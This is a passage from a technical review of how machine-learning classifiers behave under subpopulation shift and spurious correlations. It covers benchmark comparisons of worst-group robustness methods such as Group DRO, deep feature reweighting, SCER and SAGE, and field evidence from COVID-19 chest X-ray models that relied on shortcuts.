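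The falling part of the curve matters for choosing a model. Suppose one model is right on 90% of majority cases and 60% of minority cases, while another is right on 96% and 40%. The second model is more accurate on data with 90% majority cases (90.4% compared with 87%) but less accurate on an equal mixture (68% compared with 75%).

The bend also appeared in networks trained from random weights and, on MetaShift, in models trained with Group DRO and two other methods designed for distribution shift. In an experiment with equal numbers of photographs, cartoons and sketches from PACS, the models formed a curved shape in three dimensions, so the effect does not require unequal group sizes.

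Liang and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious correlation in the CIFAR-10 subset to test its role. Every training set had 10,000 images, 5,000 from each class. Each set had 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals, and only their split between the classes changed. For example, 3,000 aeroplanes, 3,000 cars, 2,000 birds and 2,000 horses would give no correlation. Replacing 1,500 of the cars with aeroplanes and 1,500 of the birds with horses would give a strong one with the same totals. The evaluation images stayed the same. The curve bent more when the correlation in training was stronger.

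### What the curve says about shortcuts

In the datasets with a spurious correlation, Liang and colleagues define the majority and minority groups by the attribute alone. The majority group in MetaShift is all indoor pictures, of cats and dogs alike, so a stronger correlation changes the ratio of cats to dogs in this group. Within-group stability can therefore hold for indoor cats and indoor dogs separately but fail for indoor pictures as a whole.

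The definition also affects what the curve shows. Their theoretical analysis assumes that, within each class, the classifier's input carries no information about the attribute. Let $T_{\text{cat}}$ and $T_{\text{dog}}$ be the shares of cats and dogs that a model classifies correctly. If the two classes are equally common, and 88% of the cats and 12% of the dogs are indoors, then

$$\text{indoor accuracy} = 0.88\,T_{\text{cat}} + 0.12\,T_{\text{dog}}, \qquad \text{outdoor accuracy} = 0.12\,T_{\text{cat}} + 0.88\,T_{\text{dog}}.$$

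Indoor accuracy minus outdoor accuracy is $0.76\,(T_{\text{cat}}-T_{\text{dog}})$. A model that classifies 90% of each species correctly gets 90% in both places. A model that leans towards "cat", with 95% of cats and 80% of dogs correct, gets 93.2% indoors and 81.8% outdoors. A third, with 99% of cats and 60% of dogs correct, gets 94.3% indoors and 64.7% outdoors. The three models lie on a curve where outdoor accuracy falls as indoor accuracy rises, even though none of them can use the background.

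A moon shape is therefore not enough to show that models use a shortcut. The CIFAR-10 experiment is harder to explain by a preference for one class, because the class sizes and evaluation images stayed the same while the correlation in training changed. Liang and colleagues also reproduced the moon shape in a simulation where the attribute matched the class in most cases. It disappeared from the simulation once training converged, but persisted on the real datasets at every training length.

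They also tested a way of predicting accuracy without labels, based on how often two models agree. On datasets without a spurious correlation, agreement closely tracked accuracy. On datasets with one, agreement was higher than accuracy, so it would overestimate performance on the new mixture. Liang and colleagues suggest this happens because models that rely on the same shortcut tend to make the same mistakes. The 2025 benchmark by Yu and colleagues found similar problems with predictors based on a model's confidence.

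### Raising the majority share in training

In their simulation, Kim and colleagues kept the test groups equal and changed only the share of training rows in which the attribute matched the class, from 50% to 90% in ten-point steps. Each row contains two normally distributed numbers. The first has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the attribute, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has a mean of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.6. They gave TabPFN 2,000 training rows and tested it on another 2,000.

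As the majority group's share rose, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy fell faster than its mean group accuracy. At a 90% share, worst-group accuracy was 31% and mean group accuracy was 66%.

The distributions are known, so these figures can be compared with the best possible ones. When 90% of training cases are majority cases, the classifier with the lowest error on that mixture is right on about 97% of majority cases and 35% of minority cases, for a mean group accuracy of 66%. TabPFN has the same mean, but its worst-group accuracy is a little lower, partly because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. A classifier that used only the second number would be right on about 80% of cases in every group. A good classifier for the skewed mixture would therefore also have low accuracy on minority groups, so TabPFN's low accuracy there does not indicate a defect.

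At the 90% setting, adaptation with DR-TFM raised the typical minority row's attention to its own group from 23% to 56% and lowered the typical majority row's from 97% to 64%.

These figures help explain why the method works. All rows in a test row's group share its class, so with two classes, an attention weight above 50% on that group is enough for a correct prediction. After adaptation, the typical minority row rose above this level, and the typical majority row stayed above it by a smaller margin. This explanation is only approximate, because the published weights are averages over several attention heads and several copies of the model.

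The simulation also suited the method. Kim and colleagues set the number of estimated groups to the true number, four, and found the groups with a Gaussian mixture model, which matches how they generated the data. In the attention experiment, the method used 2,000 additional labelled rows to measure losses.

In a second simulation, the model predicts a numerical outcome instead of a class, and the groups depend on the attribute and on whether the outcome is positive or negative. To make one sign more common for a given attribute value, Kim and colleagues shift the whole distribution of the outcome away from zero. As they point out, this changes the distributions inside the groups as well as the groups' proportions.

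The size of this change follows from the experiment's settings. Outcomes in a minority group are on average 0.48 from zero in the test data, but only 0.28 from zero in training data with 90% majority cases, where majority outcomes are on average 0.89 from zero. TabPFN's worst-group error again rose faster than its mean error, but the mixture formula cannot account for all of the rise, because minority cases in training are no longer typical of those in the test set.

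### Changing which groups a method balances

The experimenters knew the groups in these experiments. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, asked what happens when a developer chooses the wrong groups. Zhou and colleagues had already given an example in 2021 in which Group DRO failed because its groups did not directly capture the spurious correlation.

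The new experiment follows a case from chest radiography in which a diagnostic model was more accurate for one sex. Resampling the data by sex did not remove the gap. Later work found that chest drains and heart monitor wires were unevenly distributed between men and women, and that the model used them as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the gap disappeared.

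Alloula and colleagues recreated this structure in four datasets, each with a class, a spurious attribute and a second attribute. In their CheXpert task, the class is pleural effusion, the spurious attribute is a pacemaker, and the second attribute is sex. The pacemaker matches the class in 95% of the training cases for one sex and 80% for the other. The training set is split evenly by class, by pacemaker and by sex, and all eight combinations are equally common in the test set.

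A classifier that looked only for a pacemaker would be right for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other on data like the training set. The gap would suggest that the classifier treated the sexes differently, although it applied the same rule to everyone. On the test set, it would be right half the time for both sexes.

With this design, we can calculate how balancing each set of groups would change the training mixture. The distance in the table is the total variation distance from the test mixture.

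| Groups given equal weight | Pacemaker matches class, first sex | Pacemaker matches class, second sex | Distance from test mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 0.375 |
| Sex | 95% | 80% | 0.375 |
| Sex and class | 95% | 80% | 0.375 |
| Pacemaker and class | 73% | 36% | 0.171 |
| Pacemaker, sex and class | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Balancing by sex, or by sex and class, has no effect because these groups are already equal in size. Group DRO with the two sexes as groups could shift weight between them, but even with all the weight on the second sex, the pacemaker would still match the class in 80% of cases. Balancing by pacemaker and class removes the overall correlation but leaves opposite correlations in the two sexes. Only the eight-way grouping by sex, pacemaker and class fully recovers the test mixture.

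The experiment compared four methods: Group DRO, resampling, a network with a separate output layer for each group, and a method designed to remove group information from the network's features. Resampling and Group DRO used 15 ways of defining the groups, and the other two methods used 12. Some definitions split a correct group at random, some assigned cases to groups at random, and others included deliberate errors in up to half of the group labels. Including repeated runs and the ordinary models used for comparison, there were 306 models.

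Alloula and colleagues found that the choice of groups strongly affected performance, and that some choices led to worse results than ordinary training. They conclude that an accuracy gap between two groups is not enough reason to use those groups in training. Sometimes the best way to reduce a gap between the sexes would be to balance a different attribute.

They suggest that a grouping works better if reweighting its groups can bring the training mixture closer to the test mixture. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the distances in the table illustrate the same idea. The grouping also determines whether each group's contents stay the same between training and test. They change if the groups are the two sexes, because the link with pacemakers disappears, but only the proportions change if the groups are the eight combinations.

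The best grouping is easy to identify here because the experimenters know both the spurious attribute and the test mixture. A developer who has only noticed a performance gap between the sexes knows neither, and grouping by every available attribute can leave very few examples in some groups.

### Changing the data inside a minority group

Even when the groups are correctly identified, a group's makeup may change between training and test data, especially when a minority sample is too small to represent its population. To test methods under such conditions, Jo and colleagues split existing datasets so that the makeup of a minority group differed between the training and test data. They did not need to add artificial noise or data from another source.

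A variation on the two-feature example shows how a change in the mix of cases within a group can affect accuracy. Suppose the minority contains clear and unclear cases. In class +1, the core feature has mean 1.5 for clear cases and 0.5 for unclear ones. Class −1 is again the mirror image, and the standard deviation is 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature is right on 93.3% of the clear cases and 69.1% of the unclear ones. If the clear cases make up 90% of the minority in training but only 10% at test, the classifier's expected accuracy on the minority falls from 90.9% to 71.6%, even though the classifier and the minority's share of the data stay the same.

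Group DRO could protect against this change only if clear and unclear cases had separate group labels, and the change would then be an ordinary mixture shift.

Jo and colleagues report that existing robust methods consistently failed in their tests, while their own hierarchical method performed well. High worst-group accuracy on a standard test set therefore does not guarantee high accuracy when the contents of the worst group change. Jo and colleagues chose the divisions to expose this weakness and designed their method to address it, so the tests do not measure how often such changes occur in practice.

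## Benchmark comparisons of the remedies

A developer choosing between remedies needs to know how they compare on the same data. Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records in SubpopBench, the benchmark that accompanies their classification of shifts. They trained more than 10,000 models. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report higher scores, but usually on only a few datasets and with different amounts of tuning, pretraining and label information.

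### SubpopBench without group labels

Yang and colleagues tuned every method in SubpopBench by trying 16 random combinations of settings, then did three new runs with the best combination. The strictest test provided no attribute labels for training or validation, which they consider the most realistic situation. Without those labels, methods designed for groups had to treat each class as a group.

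The table shows worst-group accuracy for six methods. Classifier retraining (CRT), a technique from research on rare classes, refits the last layer with the classes balanced.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | NICO++ | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 35.0% | 59.9% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
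| Resampling by class | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 66.8% | 30.6% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 65.4% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 38.0% | 66.2% |

Methods that retrain the last layer separately had the highest averages. Deep feature reweighting, one of these methods, beat ordinary training by an average of 20.2 points on four datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA, and the chest X-ray collections CheXpert and CXRMultisite) but averaged 0.6 points worse on the other eight.

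Deep feature reweighting's 89.0% on Waterbirds is probably due largely to the validation set. The method normally refits the last layer on validation images, and in Waterbirds each class of these is split almost evenly between the two backgrounds, with 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026, *SAGE*). Balancing the classes therefore balances all four groups without using group labels. In CelebA, the validation set is about as skewed as the training set, and deep feature reweighting did no better than resampling by class.

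Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, also attributes the success of last-layer retraining to better group balance in the held-out data. Zhang tested two other explanations. The first was that held-out images avoid "neural collapse", in which a network maps all the training examples of a class to nearly the same features, but this collapse appeared only after very long training, if at all. The second was that the new last layer approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, but it did so too slowly to explain the gains. With the best class-balancing method for each dataset, ordinary training on all the data matched last-layer retraining.

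### Why rebalancing the classifier helps with only some shifts

Yang and colleagues trained the feature layers and the last layer separately to find out which part of a network needs rebalancing. For each part, they compared ordinary training with balanced sampling and reweighting. They then averaged the changes in worst-group accuracy over the datasets dominated by each type of shift.

| Dominant shift | Rebalancing the features | Rebalancing the last layer |
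|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The log-odds formula for the best classifier suggests why. In the two-feature example, a spurious correlation of 95% makes the attribute raise or lower the log-odds by 2.94. If the network has already learned the core feature, a new last layer can remove the attribute's contribution and keep the rest. Class imbalance adds a constant to the log-odds, which a new last layer can also correct.

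Attribute imbalance leaves nothing of this kind to correct. Suppose 90% of the training pictures are photographs and 10% are cartoons, with equal numbers of cats and dogs in each style. A cartoon is then equally likely to show a cat or a dog, so the attribute's contribution is already ln(0.1/0.1) = 0. If the classifier does worse on cartoons, the network probably had too few of them in training to learn good features, and a new last layer cannot supply those. Training the features on more balanced data could help, but the measured gain was only 1.1 points.

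Missing attribute labels are another obstacle, because a developer without them can balance only the classes, which leaves cartoons as rare as before. In attribute generalisation, the training data contains no examples of the new groups to rebalance.

These results limit an influential claim that ordinary training produces good enough features and only the last layer needs fixing. Yang and colleagues conclude that the claim holds for certain shifts, particularly spurious correlation.

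### How the rule for choosing a model changes the results

Training produces many versions of a model, and the developer must choose one to keep. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing on six datasets when no group labels were available. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with always picking the best version.

| Keep the version with the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
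|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Overall accuracy favours versions of a model that predict the common class too often. Worst-class accuracy exposes this error and requires only class labels, but it can hide poor accuracy on a small minority within a class. In CelebA's validation set, men make up 6% of blond people, so a 50-point drop in accuracy on blond men lowers accuracy on the blond class by 3 points.

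The rule for choosing settings can also determine whether a method beats ordinary training. In figures that Luo and colleagues collected from earlier papers, *Just Train Twice* has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA with settings chosen using group-labelled validation data, but 40.6% without those labels. Luo and colleagues report 44.6% for ordinary training.

### Why precision can fall as worst-group accuracy rises

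When each group contains a single class, a group's accuracy is the share of its cases that the classifier labels correctly. It does not count cases from other classes that are wrongly given the same label. Precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, accounts for these errors. Across the models in SubpopBench, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher mean group accuracy but lower worst-case precision.

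Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The first model detects 60 of them and wrongly flags 18 healthy patients. The second detects 85 and wrongly flags 135. The lowest class accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, but precision for "ill" falls from 77% (60/78) to 39% (85/220). The extra false alarms could matter a great deal if every flagged patient gets a biopsy.

Rebalancing often causes this kind of change because it trains the classifier for a population in which the rare class is common. The drop in precision also depends on how common the disease is, as in the earlier example of a positive test. If half the patients were ill, and each model kept the same accuracy within each class, precision would be 97% for the first model and 85% for the second.

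### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn the probability of a class given the input. A generative classifier instead learns what the inputs of each class look like, then uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_k p(x\mid k)\,P(k)}.$$

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* applies this idea to modern image and text generators. For images it uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from pictures of a given class. Classification works as follows:

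1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Give the network the noisy image and one of the possible classes, and have it estimate the noise.
3. Repeat this with different noise, and average the error for each class.
4. Choose the class with the lowest average error.

For text, the classifier is a language model that predicts each word from the words before it. Every training text starts with a marker for its class. To classify a new comment, the user runs the model once with each marker and chooses the class whose marker makes the whole comment most probable.

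The argument for this approach is that a generative network can keep learning from majority examples. Once a discriminative network can classify pictures of gulls on water from the water alone, those pictures have little further effect on its weights, whereas a generative network still has to model the gull. Measurements on CivilComments support this account. The training signal from majority comments soon almost vanished in the discriminative model, while in the generative model the signal stayed similar in both groups and grew slightly.

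A second experiment ruled out the explanation that modelling text simply produces better features. With the same architecture, a discriminative model reached 35.7% worst-group accuracy, one that also learned to predict the text without knowing its class reached 35.4%, and the generative classifier reached 61.4%.

The table compares the methods on the three benchmarks with only subpopulation shift. The best alternative is the highest-scoring of three discriminative methods designed to improve robustness.

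| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Best alternative | Generative classifier | Accuracy on data like the training data, ordinary → generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% → 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% → 91.2% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% → 79.8% |

The large gain on Waterbirds is partly due to a weak baseline. To compare the methods fairly, the study trained every network from random weights. Ordinary training scored 32.2% this way, compared with 69.1% in SubpopBench, which started from pretrained networks. The generative classifier's 79.4% is below the 89.0% that deep feature reweighting reached in SubpopBench.

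Generative training can still produce a classifier that uses the attribute. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, both approaches would arrive at the same class probabilities, and in the two-feature example both would be right on 31.9% of minority cases. Any advantage must therefore come from how the models learn from limited data.

The study's simulation supports this conclusion. It compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method that models each class as a normal distribution, with logistic regression on data with 1,024 noise features. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative method gave almost no weight to the spurious attribute with as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both the minority and the training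 mixture.

A diffusion classifier also takes a lot of compute, because it has to run a large network many times for each image and class. According to the study, this is currently impractical.

### Embedding regularisation

Developers with group labels can more directly discourage a network from relying on the attribute. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* does this with SCER, a method that adds a penalty to worst-group training. The penalty depends on each group's average embedding, where an embedding is the list of numbers the network computes for an input before its last layer.

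In Waterbirds, the difference between the average embeddings of waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land gives a spurious direction, because only the background differs. The difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. SCER averages these differences over classes and backgrounds, and then minimises

$$L_{\text{worst}} + \lambda_s\, c_s\, m_s - \lambda_c\, c_c\, m_c.$$

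Here $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst-group loss, $c_s$ and $c_c$ measure how closely the last layer's weights align with the spurious and core directions, and $m_s$ and $m_c$ are the lengths of the two differences. The constants $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_c$ set the strength of each term. When both are zero, the objective reduces to Group DRO.

SCER helped most on difficult versions of Colored MNIST. When 99% of the training digits followed the spurious correlation, its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for Group DRO and 47.5% for the best competing method. When one group was missing from training, SCER reached 59.6% and Group DRO 44.1%. Reweighting cannot help a group with no examples, but SCER's penalty can still use a spurious direction estimated from the other groups.

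The differences were much smaller on natural images, text and Waterbirds. SCER's worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 86.7% on MetaShift, 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MultiNLI. It tied with the best listed rival on CelebA, and its largest lead was 1.1 points, on MetaShift. The choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 1.1 points for an accuracy of 91.2% on 642 waterbirds on land, and 2.1 points for 91.4% on 180 blond men. Repeated training runs do not reduce this error, because they all use the same test images. Testing two methods on the same images allows a somewhat more precise estimate of the difference between them than of either accuracy, but SCER's leads are still too small to establish a ranking.

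### Generated minority examples

Oversampling repeats the same rare images, and a network can memorise them. Luo and colleagues generate new ones instead, without using group labels. Their method, SAGE, works as follows:

1. Cluster the training images within each class, using features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions.
2. Give each cluster its own artificial word, and fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion to associate that word with the cluster's images.
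3. Generate as many new images as there are training images, with more from the small clusters, and train a classifier on both.
4. Generate another set with equal numbers from each cluster, after merging clusters that are nearly the same, and use it to retrain the last layer.

The full method had a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. On all three, it beat every other listed method that used no group labels. Luo and colleagues also tested the steps separately. For the last layer, the table shows their best result from three sizes of generated set.

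| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generic generated images added | Images from small clusters added | New last layer only | Full SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2% | 70.5% | 77.5% | 88.6% | 89.5% |
| CelebA | 44.6% | 44.1% | 49.8% | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 65.6% | 70.3% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

Generic images of each class did not work as well as images of rare cases. But even images of rare cases added only 4 to 6 points when Luo and colleagues used them just to train the network. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA came from retraining the last layer on balanced data, which also does well in SubpopBench.

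On CelebA, Luo and colleagues got 82.6% by retraining the last layer on generated images and 62.8% by retraining it on real images balanced by group. They fitted the last layer once, without the repeated subsampling and regularisation that normally accompany deep feature reweighting, and they list that method's published result with real images as 88.3%. Their comparison therefore does not establish that generated images are better.

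SAGE also uses information that resampling does not, because CLIP and Stable Diffusion learned from large outside collections that probably include many pictures of blond men and birds in unusual places. A generator might help less with rare medical images that its pretraining data did not contain.

### Tabular foundation models

SubpopBench does not include tabular data, for which Kim and colleagues provide the main results. DR-TFM, their method for adapting TabPFN with groups inferred by clustering, raised average worst-group accuracy on five datasets from 47.9% to 72.6% and mean group accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. Their results table also includes XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, and income data from three US states.

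| Method | Five datasets | Income, same state | Income, different state |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 46.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN | 47.9% | 66.8% | 64.2% |
| GEORGE | 62.9% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| DR-TFM | 72.6% | 71.1% | 68.3% |

The gain on the income data was much smaller, about 4 points. In Massachusetts, adaptation lowered TabPFN's worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%. Adaptation may therefore not help a model that has no serious weakness, even when the average improvement is large.

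Group DRO gave higher worst-group accuracy than training on average loss whichever parts of TabPFN Kim and colleagues changed, not only the small network that DR-TFM adjusts. It was between 67% and 73% with Group DRO and between 45% and 49% with average loss. The method also worked on four other pretrained tabular models, with gains of 15 to 22 points on the five datasets.

Each group in these datasets combines an attribute value with a class. A model that seldom predicts the rarer class will do badly on every group in that class, so some of the gain may come from balancing the classes. Neither mean group accuracy nor worst-group accuracy would show a loss of accuracy at the original group proportions.

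### Whether larger pretraining closes the gap

Pretraining on more data usually narrows the accuracy gap between groups in image classification. Yang and colleagues compared networks pretrained on standard ImageNet, a larger version of ImageNet, and SWAG, a model family pretrained on a still larger dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently with dataset size. Architecture had mixed effects. On text, the basic version of BERT, a pretrained language model, was competitive with the alternatives.

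*The Group Robustness is in the Details* found that a larger network helps only with suitable class balancing. Zhang, who worked on the same experiments, reports that increasing a network from 3.4 to 88 million parameters raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.2% to 81.1% with the study's compromise between undersampling and oversampling. Without class balancing, scaling could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10%.

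On tabular data, pretraining alone has made little difference. TabPFN's worst-group accuracy, averaged over the five datasets, is only about two points higher than that of XGBoost, which is not pretrained. TabPFN-3.5, the successor to TabPFN, adds another 1.3 points.

The two-feature example suggests why pretraining can narrow the gap between majority and minority accuracy without closing it. Better features make the core feature less noisy, and halving its standard deviation shrinks the gap from 67 points to 10.

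These experiments do not settle the question for current vision-language models or large language models, because they used much smaller networks trained on the skewed datasets. A language model that classifies comments from a written instruction, without such training, does not learn the dataset's correlation. It may still rely on correlations from its pretraining data, so a developer would have to test it on each group separately.

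### Gains from resampling alone

A method, such as selective mixup, can improve worst-group accuracy for a reason its designers did not intend. Standard mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels. Selective mixup pairs only certain examples, such as birds of different classes on the same background. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) point out in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* that this restriction also changes how often each group appears in training.

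In Waterbirds, a random first image shows a landbird on land 73.0% of the time and a waterbird on land 1.2% of the time. Its partner must have the same background and the other class, so these percentages are swapped for the second image. Over both images, each of these two groups averages 37.1%, and each of the two groups on water averages 12.9%. The background therefore no longer predicts the class, even before the images are mixed.

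Teney and colleagues tested this explanation by training on the selected pairs without mixing them. On Waterbirds, the best form of selective mixup did no better than simple resampling with equal groups. On CivilComments, the best pairing rule worked better without mixing.

Mixing pairs of examples from the same class did improve accuracy on another dataset, a collection of yearbook portraits. This kind of pairing does not change the class frequencies. Combining it with resampling gave the best result on that dataset.

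Resampling helps only if the test mixture is closer to the resampled mixture than to the original one. Teney and colleagues found this property, which they call a "regression toward the mean", in all five datasets they studied. When they swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook data, so that the test mixture was less even than the training mixture, the methods that had improved accuracy reduced it.

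### Whether published scores are comparable

Papers often copy results for rival methods from earlier work instead of rerunning them. This matters because results can vary more between papers than between methods. The table shows the lowest and highest worst-group accuracies among the comparisons discussed here.

| Method and dataset | Lowest | Highest | Main differences in set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
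| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 73.1% | 89.9% | The lower result uses classes as groups, and the higher one uses true group labels |
| *Just Train Twice*, CelebA | 40.6% | 81.1% | The higher result uses group labels for validation |
| Deep feature reweighting, Waterbirds | 31.6% | 92.9% | The lower result starts from random weights and balances only the classes |
| Deep feature reweighting, CelebA | 62.8% | 88.3% | The lower result comes from a single fit without regularisation |

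Large differences remain even when the methods have the same label information. With true group labels, Group DRO scored 78.6% on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, and the SCER study reuses that score, but Luo and colleagues list 89.9%. Tuning is a plausible reason for the gap. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needed a much stronger penalty on large weights than usual, and a search of 16 random settings may not find a good value. SCER leads Group DRO on Waterbirds by 12.6 points if Group DRO's score is 78.6%, but by 1.3 points if it is 89.9%.

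Giving every method the same number of tuning trials may also favor methods with few settings, which need a shorter search. The search can also use group labels. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* notes that Idrissi and colleagues tuned their methods extensively with such labels in an influential study of data balancing, while oversampling by class failed on the same data with standard settings.

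Software errors can add to the differences. Teney and colleagues found duplicated data in one published code base and, in another, a model for hospital readmissions that did worse than always predicting the more common class. They therefore reran every baseline in a single code base. Even so, plain mixup lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in their experiments but raised it by 8.4 points in SubpopBench.

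Benchmarks can use different data even when the dataset has the same name. The MetaShift task in SubpopBench has 2,276 training images, and ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of 82.1%. Luo and colleagues use a version with 1,024 training images and different backgrounds, where ordinary training reaches 64.2%. Comparing SCER's 86.7% with SAGE's 79.1% therefore does not establish which method is better.

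*The Group Robustness is in the Details* acknowledges that Waterbirds also contains incorrect labels, but researchers usually report results on the uncorrected version. Suppose 3% of the labels in a test group were wrong at random. A perfect classifier would score 97%, and one that is truly 95% accurate would score 92.3%. Random errors would not change the expected order of two methods within a group, but systematic errors could. For example, if annotators had put a whole species in the wrong class, a method could score higher by learning their mistake.

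Researchers have used Waterbirds and CelebA so often that new methods may work better on these datasets than on others. In SubpopBench, for example, deep feature reweighting gained 19.9 points on Waterbirds but lost 2.6 on MultiNLI and 1.5 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of more than 300,000 chest X-rays.

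## Evidence from hospitals and other field data

Hospital and census data can show whether models fail in the same way when, unlike in Waterbirds, nobody has chosen which groups become common at evaluation. They can also show whether real shifts change only the group frequencies. Almost all of this evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers use existing data to compare a model's accuracy across places, years or groups of people.

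### COVID-19 detectors that relied on text markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models for detecting the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited such models in 2021. According to the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, they suspected that the training data had "worst-case confounding", in which all the positive cases come from one dataset and all the negative cases from another.

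The source of the image is then the attribute, and it matches the class in every training example, so two of the four groups have no training examples. A model can classify the training data perfectly by recognising the source. Reweighting cannot help groups with no examples, and Janizek says techniques for weaker associations do not work when the association is perfect.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how DeGrave and Janizek carried out the audit. Research teams usually publish instructions for building a model rather than the trained model, so they designed a model representative of dozens of studies, varied its details to create hundreds of versions, and tested these on thousands of X-rays.

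The Allen School reports that the models did well on held-out images from their own dataset but lost half their accuracy on images from elsewhere. It does not specify the measure of accuracy. DeGrave and Janizek also trained models on a second dataset from a single region, which they expected to be less confounded. These models had a similar drop on external data.

A model may perform worse at a new hospital because the scanners or patients differ, so a drop in performance does not prove that it uses a shortcut. Swapping the text between a positive and a negative X-ray tests for a shortcut more directly, because it leaves the lungs unchanged. Physics World reports that the models' performance depended on these text markers. Some maps of the image regions that most affected the predictions highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image.

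These tests show that the models used shortcuts, but not how much of the lost accuracy came from changed group frequencies. A new hospital may use its own style of marker, an attribute value absent from training, and its images may differ in other ways.

Removing everything outside the lungs may not be enough either. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux combined lung segmentation with classification. The lung areas their model relied on matched those that radiologists considered important, but they still found signs of database bias.

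In the 2021 audit, changing a model's architecture had little effect, while changing the data had a large one. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, which would fill the empty groups. They also advise developers to look for possible shortcuts with clinicians and to audit a model before using it elsewhere.

### Hidden stratification

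A class can contain unlabelled groups on which a model's accuracy differs. In a 2020 paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse.

Suppose a model detects 94% of collapsed lungs in patients who have a chest drain and 55% in patients who do not. If 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data have a drain, the measured detection rate is 86%. In an emergency department where no patient has been treated yet, the rate would be 55%, and these are the patients who most need a diagnosis. Within-group stability fails for collapsed lungs as a single group, but it can hold for treated and untreated patients separately.

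The accuracy gap between men and women in chest X-ray classification, which inspired the experiment by Alloula and colleagues, had a similar cause. Weng and colleagues (2023) altered the parts of the X-rays that differ by sex, but the gap remained. It disappeared when Olesen and colleagues (2024) balanced the test data for chest drains and heart monitor wires.

This is good field evidence for the mixture formula. If balancing the objects removes the gap, the difference between the sexes came mainly from how often each object accompanied disease, rather than from how the model handled otherwise similar men and women. However, the comparison is between two groups of patients, not training data and a later population.

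Standard demographic categories can also hide differences in model performance. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Movva and colleagues, in which the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. A hospital that checked only those categories could miss the patients for whom its model works worst.

Training methods have not solved these problems. Alloula and colleagues wrote in 2025 that benchmarks increasingly show that methods for reducing bias perform inconsistently in new settings and often do no better than ordinary training.

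### The lack of evidence from systems in use

Retrospective tests can show how a model would perform on another hospital's images, but not whether it has harmed patients. The Allen School reports that multiple hospitals deployed at least one of the faulty COVID-19 models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave said complete information about deployment was unavailable, but he thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

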